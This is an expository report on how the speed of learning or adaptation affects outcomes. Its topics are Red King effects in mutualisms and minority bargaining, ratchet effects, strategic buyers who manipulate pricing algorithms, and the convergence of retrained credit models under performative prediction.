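In conflict, adapting faster never hurts, which agrees with the Red Queen hypothesis and with Zrnic and colleagues' point about zero-sum games. In the mutualisms, the short-run results match Bergstrom and Lachmann's model wherever the source of speed has any effect, but the long-run results do not match it at all.

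Shorter generations and more mutations have no net effect in the long run. They let a species move into its preferred outcome more often, but they also make it drift out more often, by the same amount.

Selection strength works differently because it affects how likely a species is to make mistakes, meaning changes that lower its own payoff. One species has to make such a mistake before the pair can move from one stable outcome to the other. When two generous partners earn 1.5 each, the mistake with the smallest loss is for the selfish species to turn generous, which lowers its payoff by only 0.5. A species under strong selection rarely makes this mistake, so it keeps its preferred outcome. When two generous partners earn 0.5 each, the selfish species would lose 1.5 by turning generous, while the generous species would lose only 1 by turning selfish. Turning selfish would eventually move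 the generous species out of its worse outcome, but under strong selection it rarely makes that mistake and stays where it is.

Even a small difference in selection strength can help or hurt a population. With 100 individuals in each population, Veller and colleagues raised one side's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16. The ratio of time spent in that side's preferred outcome to time spent in the other rose by 35 per cent when the payoff for two generous partners was 1.5, and fell by 30 per cent when it was 0.8.

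Generation time corresponds most closely to how often a bank revises its threshold, and selection strength to how strongly the bank reacts to profits. Revision frequency and reaction strength also had different effects in the small lending markets. As in the lending market, the short-run results are the better guide when populations are large and selection is strong.

### Minorities that learn faster

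Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, noticed that two groups of people may also learn at different speeds just because one is smaller. If a minority makes up 20 per cent of a population and people meet at random, a minority member meets someone from the majority in 80 per cent of encounters, while a majority member meets someone from the minority in only 20 per cent. Minority members therefore deal with the other group four times as often, and their earnings depend much more on learning how to do it.

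In Bruner's model, two people divide 10 units by each demanding 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing. People can demand different amounts from members of their own group and members of the other group, and successful strategies spread within each group. When the groups were the same size, they split equally in nearly 60 per cent of simulations, and each group got the larger share equally often in the rest. When the minority was only 1 per cent of the population, its members got 4 and the majority got 6 in about 62 per cent of simulations. The reverse happened in less than 7 per cent.

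This happens because a low demand is safe. Against partners who choose at random, demanding 4 always earns 4, while demanding 5 earns 3.3 on average and demanding 6 earns 2. The minority learns this first and starts to demand 4 from the majority. The majority, still adjusting, then learns that it can successfully demand 6. Bruner calls this a cultural Red King effect. It requires no prejudice or difference in ability, although he does not argue that it explains most of the disadvantage real minorities face.

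As with the banks, nobody can escape by being the only one to learn more slowly. A minority member who held out for 5 would get nothing each time she met a majority member who demanded 6.

O'Connor tested whether the effect depends on Bruner's way of modelling learning. Each of her simulated people remembers the last few demands she met from the other group and makes the demand that would have done best against them, rather than copying other people. The effect appeared again, because minority members fill their memories with majority encounters sooner than the reverse. With demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the larger group was almost certain to get more in some simulations.

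The effect reversed when the low demand was 1 or 2 instead of 3 or more. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, the safe demand of 2 earns 2 against random partners, while demanding 8 earns 2.7, so fast learners have little reason to settle for the safe demand. This reversal was weaker because most of those simulations ended with equal splits.

O'Connor argues that realistic additions to the model mostly favour the majority. Risk-averse people value a small certain gain more, so they find the low demand attractive even when it is very low. Suspicion between the groups has a similar effect. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a minority of 10 per cent, the majority got the larger share in about 20 per cent of simulations when first demands were random, and in about 85 per cent when everyone began by demanding 7 from the other group. Conflict may also matter, since Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and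 Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found that majorities gain when bargaining is coercive and conflict is high.

### An experiment with 112 people

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the prediction on people bargaining for real money. They ran 14 sessions with eight participants each, ten online and four in a laboratory. In each session, the software assigned six people to a majority and two to a minority. Participants were not told that there were groups. The software matched people only with members of the other group, so over 100 rounds each minority member played every round and each majority member played about 33.

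In each round, both players chose 4 or 6 and received that amount, unless both chose 6, when they got nothing. Choosing 6 earns more on average than choosing 4 only if more than two thirds of opponents choose 4, so by the threshold rule the slower learners should have the advantage. A simulation with the same group sizes favoured the majority 65 per cent of the time.

In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 about equally often. In the last 20, minority members chose it 69 per cent of the time and majority members 50 per cent. With these payoffs, that 19-point gap is worth about 0.4 per round to the majority, on a scale from 0 to 6.

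Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right. The p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The statistical power was 0.58, so about four times in ten, an experiment of this size would miss a real effect as large as the one they observed. The results also varied widely between sessions. The minority chose 4 more often than the majority did in nine of the 14 sessions, but in one of the other five the majority chose it more often by 41 points.

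Mohseni and colleagues removed the equal split because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to it, so the experiment does not show what would happen if participants could choose it. They also hid the groups from participants, which isolates the effect of group size but makes the situation unlike most real dealings between a minority and a majority. They did not vary frequency of play separately from group size, so the results can't show that learning speed caused the difference, although the increase over a session fits that explanation.

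### Evidence from nature

There is even less evidence from other species. Ametrano, Lumbsch and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Should we hail the Red King?* that empirical evidence for the Red King was still lacking, and looked for traces of it in lichens. A lichen is a lasting partnership between a fungus and algae or cyanobacteria, which supply it with food from photosynthesis. The team compared about 2,000 genes in lichen-forming fungi and in related fungi without such partners. In two separate branches of the fungal family tree, the lichen-forming species had accumulated genetic changes significantly more slowly.

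Ametrano and colleagues attribute this to longer generations rather than to a difference in selection strength, which Veller and colleagues had identified as the main long-run driver of the Red King effect. The study also compares fungi with other fungi, whereas the theory concerns how fast a fungus evolves relative to its own algae. It shows that a species in a mutualism can evolve slowly, but because it does not measure how the partners divide the benefits, it does not show that the species gains anything by doing so.

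Not all mutualisms slow evolution. IFLScience reported on a study of ants and their partners in which both sides sometimes evolved faster, consistent with the Red Queen hypothesis. Frean and Abraham note that hosts often gain a great deal from their symbionts, but biologists have rarely found that symbionts gain much in return. Gao and colleagues cite lichens as a case in which the slower partner dominates, but they also cite fungi that live inside grasses and seem to suppress their slower host's sexual reproduction.

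Corals, which live on sugars from fast-evolving algae in their tissues, look like a good test of the theory. But *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* warns that the model may first have to allow for one coral interacting with many algal cells. Gokhale and Traulsen found that this kind of change reversed the result. The model would also need data on the genetic diversity and population structure of both partners.

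## Patient buyers and applicants who mislead a fast learner

People who expect to deal with the same decision-maker again can plan ahead, unlike ants, caterpillars or the loan applicants in the lending model. If their behaviour today changes tomorrow's rule, they may accept a loss today to mislead the decision-maker. The sooner the rule changes, the sooner they benefit, so a fast learner is easier to mislead than a slow one.

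### Targets that rise after good results

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies. Bhaskar (2013) recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that Soviet planners raised a factory's target after it met or exceeded the old one, which gave its manager less reason to do well. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current results to set future targets almost universal in economic planning. He models a manager who weighs the reward for better results now against harder targets later. The resulting loss of effort is called the ratchet effect.

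A small model made for this report shows how the effect depends on the planner's speed. A manager earns 1 for every unit he produces above his target and loses 1 for every unit below it. The cost of producing one more unit rises in proportion to output. With a fixed target, he would produce 100 units a year. He values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's (a discount factor, γ, of 0.9). Each year, the planner moves the target a fraction w of the way from its old level to the manager's latest output.

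If the planner moves the target all the way, an extra unit earns the manager 1 this year and costs him 1 next year, which is worth 0.9 to him today. His net gain is 0.1, so he works as if the bonus were a tenth of its real size. If the planner moves it only part of the way, an extra unit raises next year's target by w, the following year's by w(1 − w), and so on. Adding up these losses leaves the manager with a fraction

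(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γw)

of the bonus.

| Share of the gap the planner closes each year | Manager's yearly output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 53 |
| 25% | 31 |
| 50% | 18 |
| 100% | 10 |

Speed here means the size of each step, and even small steps lead to large losses. The planner still has a reason to take them, because if a fixed target is too low, the planner pays an unnecessary bonus every year. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, adds that a superior who doesn't know what is achievable has to rely more on the latest result, so subordinates in the model hold back more. They hold back less when results are noisy, because the superior gives noisy results less weight.

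Weitzman's planner follows a revision rule that the manager knows in advance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, object that real planners rarely bind themselves like this. In their two-year model, the planner sees the first year's output and then chooses whatever payment scheme looks best for the second. A firm that reveals it is productive keeps less profit in the second year, so it has a reason to look unproductive. To overcome this, the planner may have to pay more per extra unit in the first year than would be best if the relationship lasted only one year.

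### A worker who hides her talent

In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) tested a two-stage version of the problem in a laboratory. A worker rents a food stand from a firm and keeps what she earns after paying the rent. One worker in three is talented, but the firm sees only whether output is high or low. The rent is 15 in the first stage. In the second, which counts for twice as much, the firm can charge 30 or 66, and only a talented worker can afford 66.

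| Talented worker's choice | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High output, after which the firm charges 66 | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Low output, after which the firm charges 30 | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 |

By working below her ability in the first stage, she gives up 12.5 and saves 36 in the second.

Students in France played the firms and the talented workers, while a computer played the other workers. Talented workers chose low output about 4 per cent of the time in the one-stage game and 61 per cent of the time in the first stage of the two-stage game. Firms charged the high rent after 92.5 per cent of high outputs and only 11.9 per cent of low ones. At those rates, a worker earned about 88 on average by hiding her talent and about 72 by revealing it.

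Only 14 people played talented workers in this version of the game. Four of them always chose high output, apparently because they did not see the problem. Charness and colleagues also describe an earlier, more complicated experiment in which most people revealed their type and the other side often did not exploit it. In another experiment, with Chinese factory managers as well as students, a ratchet effect appeared only after the players had had time to learn.

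The experiment shows that people will mislead a decision-maker who reacts, but not that the decision-maker ends up worse off. The firm's only income is the rent. It gets 81 from a talented worker who reveals her talent and 45 from one who hides it, which is also what it would get if it could never raise the rent. The worker alone bears the cost of hiding. Weitzman's planner differs because it wants the output itself.

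### Mixed evidence from workplaces

Since the 1930s, case studies have described workers who hold back. Charness and colleagues quote an employee of a tyre factory where piece workers had pushed their pay up to $12 a day. Management cut the rate at once, and the workers then made sure never to earn more than $7. Hwang cites a more recent study by Bouwens and Kroos, who found that shop managers with good sales in the first three quarters of the year slackened in the fourth and then easily met the next year's target.

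But in *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond report a very small ratchet effect in two field experiments with 3,000 warehouse workers whose future piece rates depended on their current effort, even though the workers responded strongly to incentives. Their later paper, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (2025), concludes that complexity can keep workers from noticing parts of a pay scheme, so that they work harder than a fully rational person would.

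Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys to study high-level managers and executives. The managers' targets rose after good results, yet they expected the next year's target to be easier to meet. One explanation is that the targets rose by less than the managers' prospects had improved. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, so managers may work hard under a rising target if they trust their superiors not to take back all of their gains.

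Revising a target is therefore not enough to make people hold back. They also have to understand how their results will change the target, and expect the change to hurt them. The theoretical work on pricing and classification assumes that people understand the decision-maker's algorithm completely, so it covers the worst case.

### A buyer who refuses on purpose

Web publishers sell advertising space through automatic auctions, many of which attract only one bidder. With one bidder, the seller in effect posts a price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that the same advertiser may want thousands of slots a day, so the seller can learn from its decisions.

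Suppose a slot is worth €1 to the buyer. If she accepts every price up to €1, a good learning algorithm will soon charge her nearly €1. If she refuses everything above 5 cents, the same algorithm will learn to charge 5 cents.

Researchers usually judge such an algorithm by its regret, the revenue it lost compared with the best fixed price in hindsight. Amin and colleagues observe that the smaller an algorithm's regret, the faster this buyer can push its price down. The best fixed price in hindsight was 5 cents, so the seller ends up with almost no regret and almost no revenue. They therefore propose strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who never misled it.

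Their simplest remedy is an algorithm that starts at the highest possible price, cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and never raises it. The size of the cut determines how much a refusal is worth to the buyer. The table, calculated for this report, is for a buyer who values a slot at €1, has a discount factor of 0.9 per round and chooses the best moment to start accepting.

| | Seller cuts by 10% | Seller cuts by 1% |
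|---|---|---|
| Refusals before the buyer starts accepting | 7 | 9 |
| Price from then on | 48 cents | 91 cents |
| Seller's revenue over 10,000 rounds | about €4,780 | about €9,130 |

The slower seller earns nearly twice as much. A cut of 1 per cent is close to what Amin and colleagues recommend for 10,000 rounds. But the slower seller waits longer for a sale when the buyer really does value the slot less. If it is worth only 50 cents to her, the slower seller makes no sale for at least 69 rounds, compared with seven for the faster one.

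When the buyer's value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues use a different algorithm, which runs in longer and longer phases. In each phase, it tries each price for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. After the trial rounds, the buyer has no reason to mislead the seller, because her decisions no longer affect any future price. She does have a reason to mislead the seller during the trial rounds, but the longer they last, the more good purchases she has to give up to do it.

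None of this works against a buyer with unlimited patience. A buyer's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many rounds ahead she cares about, and is 10 when γ is 0.9. Amin and colleagues proved that the worst-case strategic regret of any seller algorithm grows at least in proportion to this horizon. If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, the seller can lose a fixed share of its revenue for as long as they trade.

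The patient buyer has become the leader, in the sense of the spam-filter example, and the seller does badly as a follower, as the banks do. If the seller held its price just below €1, the buyer would pay it.

Research on auctions has since moved beyond the single buyer. In *Learning in repeated auctions*, Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020) survey how strategic bidders can manipulate repeated auctions, for example to lower the reserve price, the minimum a seller will accept. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) reverses the roles and examines which learning algorithms protect bidders from an auctioneer who knows how they learn.

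### How long a delay has to be

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) turned slow learning into a general design principle in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. In their model, a decision-maker announces a rule each round, and a person who knows the decision-maker's learning algorithm responds to it. The person gets a payoff between 0 and 1 each round. Her discount factor γ may reflect impatience or the chance that she will still be taking part in the next round.

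The decision-maker introduces a delay of D rounds, so that nothing she does today can affect the rule until D rounds from now. The most she can gain by misleading it is then a payoff of 1 in every round from that point on, which is worth

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

to her today. Call this amount ε. She will never give up more than ε today, because she can't get more than that back, so her response is always within ε of her best response for the current round.

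The decision-maker can choose ε and solve for the delay:

D = ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this gives ln(1,000)/0.105, or about 66 rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues use a simpler, more conservative formula that gives 70.

| Discount factor per round | Horizon in rounds | Delay for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |

Patience affects the delay far more than precision does. Starting from γ = 0.9, making ε ten times smaller adds only 22 rounds, while making the horizon ten times longer multiplies the delay by 14.

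Dealing with people more often does not help either. Suppose the 66 rounds are days, and the seller switches from one sale a day to ten. The buyer's patience per day stays the same, so her discount factor per sale rises to about 0.99. The formula now requires 870 sales, which take 87 days instead of 66. A faster computer can't shorten this wait, because its length depends on the buyer's patience.

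### Learning while waiting

Even with the delay, the buyer may depart slightly from her best response, and a small loss for her can mean a large loss for the seller. If she values a slot at 50 cents and refuses it at 49.5, she gives up half a cent and the seller loses 49.5 cents. A delayed algorithm therefore also has to tolerate slightly misleading answers.

For a buyer whose value never changes, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the range where the value could lie. If the range is 0 to €1 and she accepts a price of 50 cents, an ordinary search rules out values below 50 cents, while theirs rules out only those below 25. Each test then removes a quarter of the range instead of half, so finding her value to within a cent takes 17 tests instead of seven.

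After each test, the seller waits long enough to make lying unprofitable for the buyer, and in the meantime charges a price it is confident she will accept. As the search narrows, this price gets closer to her value, so waiting costs the seller less.

When values vary, their algorithm tries several prices in rotation and drops those that are clearly worse. A delay makes it drop a bad price later than it could have. With ten prices and a delay of 66 rounds, this adds roughly 190 sales at bad prices in total, however long the run lasts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is √T plus the buyer's horizon, where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds with a horizon of 10, that is 100 plus 10, so the buyer's patience adds little.

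Batching is often an easier way to create a delay. The decision-maker keeps its rule fixed for B rounds, then updates on all the data from those rounds at once. However, someone in the last round of a batch can still influence the rule one round later. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by running two copies of the algorithm on alternate batches, so that data from one batch cannot affect the rule until two batches later. They proved that this at most doubles the regret.

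### The price of delay for a classifier

In their version of strategic classification, the decision-maker announces a linear classifier each round. A person with an unfavourable true label can then alter her features at a cost, and the decision-maker learns the true label afterwards. An existing algorithm handles people who do not look ahead. It learns by trial and error, like Zrnic and colleagues' proactive decision-maker, and its total regret grows like

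√d · T^(3/4)

where d is the number of features.

To create a delay of D rounds, Haghtalab and colleagues run D separate copies of this algorithm in turn. With a delay of 66, the first copy handles rounds 1, 67, 133 and so on, and learns only from those. Each copy sees T/D rounds, so the total is D · √d · (T/D)^(3/4), which equals D^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4). Since D is roughly proportional to the person's horizon, their bound for patient people is

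(1/(1 − γ))^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4)

apart from logarithms and a term in d² that matters less as T grows.

With 66 copies, the bound is about 2.9 times as high as without a delay. Regret per round falls so slowly in this algorithm that reaching the same average takes 66 times as many rounds. The copies waste data because none of them learns from the others' data.

The theorem also requires a much smaller ε than 0.01. For γ = 0.9, ten features, a million rounds and the remaining constants set to 1, it prescribes a delay of 399 rounds, which raises the factor to about 4.5. Haghtalab and colleagues expect that newer algorithms could improve the bound, but they did not adapt those algorithms to patient people.

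Choosing the delay requires knowing γ. Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement for pricing and for security games, in which a defender learns which targets to guard. They run copies of the learning algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine what the copies learn. They do not do this for classification, so a decision-maker there would have to guess γ. Overestimating people's patience slows learning, but underestimating it leaves them with a reason to mislead the algorithm.

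Their guarantees also don't account for the losses a delay causes when conditions change. In the pricing model, the buyer's values always come from the same distribution, and in the classification model, the benchmark is the best single classifier for the whole period. Suppose instead that a slot's value to the buyer rises by a tenth of a cent each day. A seller using information that is 66 days old undercharges by 6.6 cents, much more than the one cent by which the buyer might otherwise mislead the seller. If the value rose ten times as fast, the seller would undercharge by 66 cents, and would do better to shorten the delay and accept some manipulation.

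A decision-maker also has to keep to the delay when it would rather not. Once a bank has data showing that its threshold is too low, it gains by raising the threshold immediately, and applicants who expect this will ignore any announced delay. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the decision-maker commits to its algorithm in advance, and they imagine a third party that holds back the data. A reputation may also make the commitment credible. Bhaskar mentions Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that became known for never cutting a piece rate in response to what it learned from its workers' output.

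### When nobody gains by misleading the learner

The problem disappears if people deal with the decision-maker only once. Amin and colleagues note that when a new buyer arrives each round and the price depends only on earlier buyers, no buyer can gain by refusing a good offer. Similarly, someone who applies for a mortgage and doesn't expect to apply again may still game the score to get the loan, but she has no reason to give it up to get a better rule later.

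Impatience has nearly the same effect. At γ = 0.5, a delay of eight rounds is enough. Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are often impatient, because a film advertisement is almost worthless long after the film's release.

Turnover and competition also help. When Charness and colleagues let two firms compete for each worker, talented workers chose high output in the first stage all 180 times, since a worker whose firm raised the rent could go to the other one. When two workers competed for each firm, talented workers chose high output 88 per cent of the time, since a worker who might not be rehired has less to gain from hiding her talent. Borrowers who can easily change lenders also have little reason to mislead their current lender.

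In a large crowd, even patient people who return every day may have no reason to mislead the decision-maker. Suppose one applicant's data can change her own payoff in any later round by at most 1/100,000. With γ = 0.9 and no delay, her total future gain from misleading the decision-maker is worth at most 9/100,000 to her today. A bank with many applicants could therefore retrain every night without giving any of them a reason to mislead it, as long as no single applicant has much influence on the model. Differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much one person's data can change a result, can enforce this condition, and researchers have used it for this purpose in auctions.

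A crowd does not offer this protection if one organisation acts for many of its members. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of a tutoring school that prepares students for an exam. Each student may take the exam only once, but the school returns every year with enough students to influence how the examiners change the exam. A company that advises thousands of loan applicants could be in the same position, and if the bank retrained every night, the company could learn from the results by the next morning.

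## Retraining a credit model again and again: overshoot and convergence

A patient buyer harms a fast learner on purpose, but retraining can also fail when nobody plans ahead and the bank has no competitors. Each time the bank retrains, it corrects its model using data that the previous model helped to produce. If one correction is too large, the next has to be larger still.

Suppose a bank's scoring model gives applicants θ points for each open credit line. Reliable borrowers tend to have more credit lines, so the count helps predict repayment, but the more points each line earns, the more people open one just to raise their score. When the bank refits the model to applications it received while each line earned θ points, the best-fitting new value is 10 − 1.5θ points per line. These numbers are an illustration invented for this report.

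At 4 points, retraining changes nothing, because 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. A bank that starts at 5 never reaches 4. Five points attract so much gaming that the new fit is 2.5. At 2.5 points there is much less gaming, so the number of credit lines looks reliable again and the fit rises to 6.25. The next values are about 0.6, 9.1 and −3.6. Every retraining multiplies the distance from 4 by −1.5, so the bank overshoots 4 by more each time.

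A bank that moves only halfway to each new fit goes from 5 to 3.75, then 4.06, then 3.98. Its distance from 4 changes by a factor of −0.25 per step, so it still overshoots, but by less each time. In general, if the new fit is a + bθ and the bank closes a share η of the gap between its current value and the new fit, each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by

1 − η(1 − b)

| Share of the gap the bank closes | Factor if b = −1.5 | Factor if b = 1.2 |
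|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | −1 | 1.16 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 1.02 |

With b = −1.5, a bank that closes 40 per cent of the gap reaches 4 in a single step. Larger steps overshoot, and above 80 per cent each swing is larger than the last. Faster adaptation, in the sense of larger steps, backfires here only because applicants react strongly, without any scheming on their part. If b were between −1 and 0, even full retraining would converge.

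The last column shows positive feedback. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in *Performative Prediction*. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. If each extra point of predicted risk adds 1.2 points to the risk the bank finds at the next retraining, its predictions move away from the fixed point whatever the step size. With a full step, their distance from the fixed point grows by a factor of 1.2 at each retraining. Moving only a tenth of the way toward the newly measured risk reduces that factor to 1.02, which slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

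### Speed, steps and delay

The swings in the credit-line example look like a result of speed, but they disappear if both sides adjust continuously. Let p be the population's reaction, measured by how much it changes the best-fitting value. In a second illustration made for this report,

θ' = r(a + p − θ)

p' = s(−kθ − p)

where a prime means a rate of change. The bank moves towards the value that fits the current data, at speed r, while the population moves towards its full reaction to the current model, at speed s. With a = 10 and k = 1.5, the fixed point is again θ = 4.

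A system of this kind is stable if r + s and rs(1 + k) are both positive, which is true for every positive k and every pair of speeds. With k = 1.5, the bank's value swings on its way to 4 unless one side is at least 7.9 times as fast as the other, so there are no swings when the bank is much faster than its applicants. Any swings that do occur die out, unlike the cycles in the recourse variant of the lending model.

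So speed alone does not cause the instability. The bank in the credit-line example fails because it makes a large jump based on what applicants did under the old model, and sees nothing of their new reaction until the jump is complete. Delay can do the same to a bank that adjusts smoothly. If applicants react at once, but the bank sees their data only after a time τ, its equation becomes

θ'(t) = r(a − kθ(t − τ) − θ(t))

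With k = 1.5, this system settles only if r × τ is below about 2.06. If a lender waits six months for repayment data, r must therefore stay below about 0.34 per month, a speed that would close about 29 per cent of a fixed gap in a month. At higher speeds, the swings grow. If the data arrived after three months, the lender could adapt twice as fast and the system would still settle. When k is below 1, the system settles at any speed, however long the delay.

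### The condition from 2020

The credit-line example has a single parameter, while real credit models have many. The general theory starts with Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced performative prediction in 2020. The term covers any prediction in which the deployed model changes the data on which it will later be judged. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows when a decision-maker deploys a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. Full retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation, is then

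θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

At each retraining, the decision-maker picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data its last model led to. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, as it did for the bank at 4 points.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and a sharper curve makes the new model move less. Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, and so how far the new model moves. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, the credit-line example has γ = β and ε = 1.5, so the bound is 1.5, matching the size of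 the actual factor.

Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never converges for any ε of γ/β or more, so the condition can't be relaxed in general. They also describe a case with no stable model, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Traffic forecasts can work like this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes a navigation system whose recommended route fills up with the drivers who follow it. Under the 0-or-1 rule, full retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 and is wrong every time. If the decision-maker moves only halfway to the retrained prediction each time, the prediction ends up alternating between one third and two thirds. This reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.44, but the model never settles.

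To test the condition, Perdomo and colleagues built a simulated lender from the records of 18,357 people in a public credit dataset. The lender used logistic regression on ten features. Applicants could game three of them: how much of their credit they used, and their numbers of open credit lines and real-estate loans. A larger ε made gaming easier. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was too large.

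The condition turned out to be very cautious. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 satisfied it, but later researchers who adapted the same simulator saw retraining converge at ε = 25. If a bank violates the condition, its retraining may still converge, but this is no longer guaranteed.

### Applicants who react late

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) examines what happens when some applicants learn about a new model later than others. In its setup, the quickest group reacts to the bank's current model, the next group reacts to the previous model, and so on. If the 2020 condition holds, the process converges whether the bank retrains every round or waits until every group has caught up.

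The credit-line example shows that waiting to retrain can be less safe than retraining every round. A calculation made for this report divides the applicants into three equal groups that react with these delays. A bank that has long used 5 points and now retrains every round moves to 2.5, 3.75, 4.4, 4.7, 3.6, 3.7 and 4.0, and its remaining swings die out. If the bank instead waits for all three groups to react before each retraining, it gets the old sequence of 2.5, 6.25, 0.6 and so on, which diverges. Retraining every round works like taking a smaller step because the bank sees only part of the reaction to its latest model, averaged with reactions to earlier ones.

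In their simulation, Brown and colleagues gave each of three groups a copy of the 18,357 records and ran 300 rounds at ε = 1, 25 and 75. The bank that waited between retrainings often needed fewer of them, but the bank that retrained every round always converged in less time. At ε = 1 and 25, both banks reached high accuracy long before their models stopped changing. At ε = 75, accuracy rose much more slowly for the bank that waited.

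Brown and colleagues had expected that waiting might be fairer to the slow groups. Over the first ten rounds at ε = 25, the quickest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 per cent more when it waited. They don't consider this a clear advantage for either schedule, and the gap between the groups later disappeared under both.

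Late reactions can still be harmful if they accumulate. In another of their examples, today's data depend on both yesterday's data and the new model, which push in the same direction. Retraining would converge for any ε below 1 if yesterday's data had no effect, but with that effect ε must be below one half. At ε = 0.6, retraining every round multiplies the error by 1.2 each time, and waiting for the population to settle before retraining multiplies it by 1.5. This is again positive feedback stronger than one, and the bank cannot avoid it by changing its retraining schedule.

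### Greedy and lazy deployment

A bank also has to decide how much data to collect before deploying a new model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two schedules. Under greedy deployment, the bank adjusts its model after every new data point and deploys the new version immediately. Under lazy deployment, it keeps one model in use while it adjusts a copy on many data points, then deploys the copy.

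In the experiments, greedy deployment generally did better than lazy deployment when the population reacted weakly, and worse when it reacted strongly. This is probably because one loan gives little information about the best model, so each greedy adjustment is partly random, and a sensitive population reacts to the random part too. Lazy deployment averages out much of this noise before anybody can react to it.

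Both schedules are harder to judge when the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines the two kinds of change. In each round, a share of the data comes from people who react to the model, and the rest comes from a source the model does not affect. The paper measures a method by its stability regret, which is how much its total loss exceeds that of the models that would have been stable in each round.

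People who don't react to the model make retraining more stable. If 40 per cent of applicants ignore it, the others can react about 1.7 times as strongly before retraining stops converging. In the credit-line example, the overall reaction would fall from −1.5 to −0.9, and full retraining would converge. The same share would reduce a positive feedback of 1.2 to 0.72, which would also stop the runaway that small steps could only delay.

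Lee and Zrnic tested this with a credit-card dataset of 30,000 people. They fitted a normal distribution to the features of 1,500 of them and simulated applicants who shifted the features they could change, but not those they couldn't, such as age. They then added people who did not react, in shares that shrank at different rates over time. When these people's features changed at random from round to round, retraining did best if their share shrank quickly. When their features stayed fixed, the order reversed, and retraining did best if nobody reacted. Lazy deployment showed the same pattern.

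The experiment doesn't show how often a lender should retrain, because Lee and Zrnic varied the population, not the lender's pace. Their theory is a little more informative. For both full retraining and lazy deployment, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the total distance the stable model moves. For greedy deployment, they could show that average regret vanishes if the outside changes die away quickly, but they couldn't show it without that condition. They don't know whether the condition reflects a real weakness of greedy deployment or a limit of their proof.

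### Strong feedback and stable signals

The 2020 condition guarantees convergence for a bank only when reactions to its model are weak, and a platform that decides what people see may have a very strong effect on what they click. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proved that retraining can still converge when reactions are strong, if the decision-maker suitably regularises or rescales its model and the outcome contains a part that the model doesn't influence, which Hardt calls the stable signal. For a video platform, the stable signal might be a video's quality, which affects how long people watch it wherever the platform displays it.

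Regularisation means adding a penalty for large parameters when fitting the model. Engineers usually do this to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it limits the feedback. With a penalty of strength δ on the squared size of the prediction, the new fit in the notation of the credit-line example becomes

(a + bθ) / (1 + δ)

and retraining converges if the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ. With b = 1.2 and δ = 1, each retraining multiplies the error by 0.6. Unlike small steps, a large enough penalty works against positive feedback of any strength.

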